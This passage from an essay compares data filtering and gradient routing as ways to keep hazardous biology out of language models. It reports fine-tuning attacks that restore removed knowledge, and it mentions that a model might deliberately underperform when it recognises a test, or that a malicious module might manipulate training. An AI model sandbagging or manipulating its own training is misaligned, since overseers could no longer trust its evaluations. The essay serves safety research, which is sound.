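Tests can prove that knowledge remains, because one successful recovery is enough, but they can't prove that it is gone. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limitation in their own method, and Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues note in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that people have sometimes discovered hidden capabilities in models long after release. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back when someone finds a better attack.

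A stronger guarantee has to come from how the developer trained the model. If the remaining weights never received an update from a document, directly or through other parts of the network, they can't contain what only that document said. SISA offers this guarantee, and so do LoRA adapters on a filtered model. GRAM and SGTM don't, because they let some sensitive or unlabelled text update the general weights. The guarantee covers only the documents that someone identified, and a capable model may still infer the missing knowledge from the rest of its training data.

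## When is this better than filtering the training data?

Data filtering gives this kind of guarantee without changing the network. It also avoids the risk of damaging the model by deleting part of it after training, and no copy that learned from the discarded text ever exists to be stolen. Routing is more complicated, so it is only worth using when it has some advantage over filtering.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

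Some of the best public evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues), which pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. They were larger than any GRAM model and were trained on about five times as much text as the largest GRAM model.

The filter used a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. The strong version removed every document with at least two of these terms, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weak version did the same for most of training, but for the last 50 billion tokens it ran a classifier on the flagged documents and kept those labeled safe. Every version of the filter added less than 1% to the training computation.

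The blocklist caught about 98% of the hazardous documents in two test sets, but only 58% of the documents it flagged in one set and 44% in the other were hazardous. Its precision was probably even lower on ordinary web text, since the classifier rated only about one in nine of the flagged pretraining documents as more likely than not to be hazardous. The web pages in the test sets were ones the blocklist had already flagged, so the 98% doesn't show how many hazardous web pages it misses.

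The results were good despite this crude filter. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, after removing questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model scores each answer separately, without the other options in its input. Guessing gives 25% on both.

| | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
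|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models remained resistant through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what existing post-training defences could withstand. They point out that this isn't much computation, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computation. The WMDP benchmark and its datasets, which they used for the attack, cost over $200,000 to make.

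O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt. The models answered questions about a paper well when the prompt included its abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract, and routing offers no protection here either.

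### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Hazardous material often appears in a few sentences of an otherwise harmless document. Models can learn from such fragments, as when GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from short phrases quoted in English web pages. A filter that removes whole documents has to either keep the hazardous sentences or discard a lot of harmless text with them.

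Rathi and Radford avoid this choice in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained a small classifier to label individual tokens, with medicine as the forget data and biology as part of the retain data. They then pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters in two ways. In one, the model saw the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, they also replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

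The second method worked better, and its effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model needed only about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computation to predict medical text equally well, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. By the measure Shilov and colleagues used for SGTM, these are compute penalties of 99.99% and 97%. SGTM's penalty on biology was 99%, but the subjects, models and labels were all different, so these figures don't show whether SGTM is better than filtering.

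The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly below the unfiltered model on biology. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore their medical knowledge as to restore that of a model treated with RMU. With document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as many, a far smaller advantage over post-training defences than the one reported in *Deep Ignorance*. The benefit of filtering therefore depends heavily on the choice of filter and the choice of attack.

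A model that has never learned a subject might also be bad at recognising questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that never saw medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

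Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with size could reverse. A model that is capable enough might learn a lot from the few examples a filter misses, or use a search tool to find what it lacks.

### What do developers say they filter?

In its 2025 model card for gpt-oss, a pair of models with published weights, OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half, according to a companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025).

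The company's 2026 documents are less specific. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes filtering out personal information and using safety classifiers to "prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content", such as sexual content involving a minor. This description doesn't mention biology or weapons. OpenAI used the same wording in August 2026 for two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. It may still filter hazardous biology, since the wording is general enough to include it.

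In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Yanda Chen, Mycal Tucker and colleagues removed documents about weapons of mass destruction and pretrained a medium-sized model on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model already scored so close to guessing that the result is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a highly capable model.

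Their experiment also shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. A large model prompted with a definition of harmful content was the best classifier on artificial test documents. But when they used it to double-check what a smaller, fine-tuned classifier had flagged, the filtering worked less well than with the smaller classifier alone, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

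An Anthropic employee has since explained that the company decided not to rely on data filtering to limit what its models learn about chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific material had little effect, and removing enough to make a difference would probably have made the models much less useful for science.

O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mention filtering, but none says precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether filtering has made any widely used model safer.

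### The case for routing

In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) argues that filtering depends too much on good labels. Because of absorption, routing can tolerate documents that the labeling missed, as long as the designated part of the network is large enough to store what it learns about the subject.

When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They found that lowering the classifier's threshold partly compensates for this, because it removes more hazardous text along with more harmless text. A large enough model can still learn most harmless subjects from what remains, although the most aggressive filters did reduce general performance.

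The fairest comparison for routing is therefore with a strict filter, and Shilov and colleagues made that comparison in their Wikipedia experiment. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter and did less harm to knowledge of medicine and chemistry, but it did worse on general knowledge.

Nardo also argues that routing would let a developer see when a model draws on sensitive knowledge. If the knowledge is in a known part of the network, the developer can gradually turn that part down and watch how the answers change. For example, the developer could route text about how companies test AI models to a separate module. If the model did better on a dangerous task with that module off, it might have been deliberately underperforming because it recognised the test.

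This idea is attractive, but there is little evidence for it. Nardo cites an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues made a model mention California by adjusting one dimension of its activations. This shows control over a topic, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell when a model is relying on it. Turning off a module could also change the answers by damaging the model in other ways. If the answers don't change, the model may have used a copy of the knowledge in its general weights.

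All these methods need labels, and Nardo suggests that people who publish hazardous documents add a standard mark for each kind of danger. A commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* speculated that a malicious part of the network might use the marks to tell when training would change other parts but not itself, then deliberately cause errors to influence what those parts learn. A developer could probably avoid this by deleting the marks from the training text and using them only to choose the masks.

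### Is one run really as good as sixteen?

Routing's most easily quantified advantage is the number of model versions it produces. If each of four sensitive subjects can be present or absent, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Filtering would need 16 pretraining runs to cover them all, while GRAM would need one. Nardo lists 16 kinds of dangerous knowledge, which would give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations.

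These numbers overstate the practical saving, because few developers would want every combination. A company might want six versions: a public one with none of the four subjects, one for each type of specialist, and one with everything. Roland and colleagues cover the first five in their main results and the last in a separate test. The other ten combinations, with two or three subjects each, should work if all four modules work together, but would still need testing.

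Filtering can also produce several versions without a full pretraining run for each. A developer can pretrain one model on filtered text, then train copies of it, each on some of the removed text. If each copy needs extra training equal to 5% of a pretraining run, six versions take the compute of 1 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.25 runs, and all 16 take 1.75.

Roland and colleagues tested this approach on their 800-million-parameter models. With the same total training compute as one ordinary run, it matched separate filtered runs about as well as GRAM did. Rathi and Radford recommend something similar, with a filtered model for the public and a full one for trusted users. They expect restoring the removed material to take fairly few resources for the developer but still a lot for an attacker.

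The remaining difference is how much storage and computing the models need. In Roland and colleagues' test, five separate versions had five times as many parameters as one model. GRAM's four modules added about 200 million parameters to the original 800 million, which all its versions shared. The saving matters most when a company has many specialised versions that each get little use. LoRA adapters save space in the same way, but they did not combine well.

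### The objections to routing

Sanderson, replying to Nardo, argued that leading developers would choose whichever method reduced performance less, and that this would usually be filtering. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, removing more of the forget data's content also made the model worse at everything else. Sanderson thought routing's real advantage was that it could be used when labels were too incomplete for good filtering. With nearly complete labels, he expected filtering to work better.

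Later results mostly support this view, though routing's disadvantage has shrunk. On general knowledge, SGTM was still clearly less efficient than filtering. GRAM nearly matched filtering when every label was correct. When half the labels were missing, it did slightly worse than filtering on general text but removed far more of the sensitive subjects, so a developer might well accept the loss.

Another reader of Nardo's post expected backpropagation to carry what the designated weights learned into earlier layers. SGTM, published three months later, largely prevents this for labelled text.

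Routing is also harder to set up than filtering. GRAM has several settings to tune, and a developer may discover a bad choice only after an expensive training run, as with the extra sensitive text in Roland and colleagues' largest model. A filter has settings too, but before training starts, a developer can inspect the text it removes.

No published test of routing during pretraining has used a model with more than 5 billion parameters. The public evidence for filtering doesn't extend to much larger models, as those in *Deep Ignorance* had only 6.9 billion.

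A more basic objection is that routing creates a model with the dangerous knowledge. Anyone who steals the weights before the developer deletes the modules gets everything, and a company that serves specialists has to keep the modules indefinitely. Filtering avoids this only if the developer never makes a full version. If biosecurity researchers need a model with virology knowledge, the developer has to make one under either method. A separate virology model could run on a few well-guarded machines. Serving everyone from one GRAM model would put the virology module on many more, unless the company also kept the module on separate machines.

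### Choosing between them

Filtering is the better default for a model with published weights. The developer needs only one version and can't monitor prompts or withdraw the model later, so it makes sense to choose the method with the strongest evidence that it withstands fine-tuning. Routing becomes attractive if the labels are poor, because the developer can delete the designated parameters before publication. But its advantage over filtering has to remain after the model is fine-tuned to relearn the removed material, and in SGTM's Wikipedia experiment most of that advantage disappeared.

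A company that keeps its weights private has more reason to consider routing, especially if it wants to offer many versions of the model that cover different combinations of subjects. If it needs only a public version and one or two specialist versions, filtering followed by extra training is simpler and has no obvious disadvantage. A company that has no use for the knowledge should filter it out if it can identify most of the relevant text.

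Which examples the labels miss matters more than how many errors they contain. Routing has the advantage over filtering when the labels miss examples at random. Both methods have trouble if the missed examples follow a pattern, such as everything written in another language, and Roland and colleagues list how well routing works in that case as an open question.

The choice depends on how much the dangerous subject overlaps with useful knowledge. When the subject is fairly separate, a developer can filter aggressively and lose little useful text, as O'Brien and colleagues did. With moderate overlap, such as between biology and medicine, a strict filter removes a lot of useful text. Routing may preserve more because it can keep the ambiguous documents in training. If the overlap is nearly complete, neither method will work, because the general weights will learn the dangerous material from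 texts that nobody would want to remove. The developer then has to control access to the whole model or rely on refusals and monitoring.

A developer could also combine the methods by filtering out the most dangerous documents and routing the ambiguous ones, so that no version of the model learns directly from the worst material. But absorption depends on clear examples to establish the right features in the designated parameters, and the filter would remove those examples.
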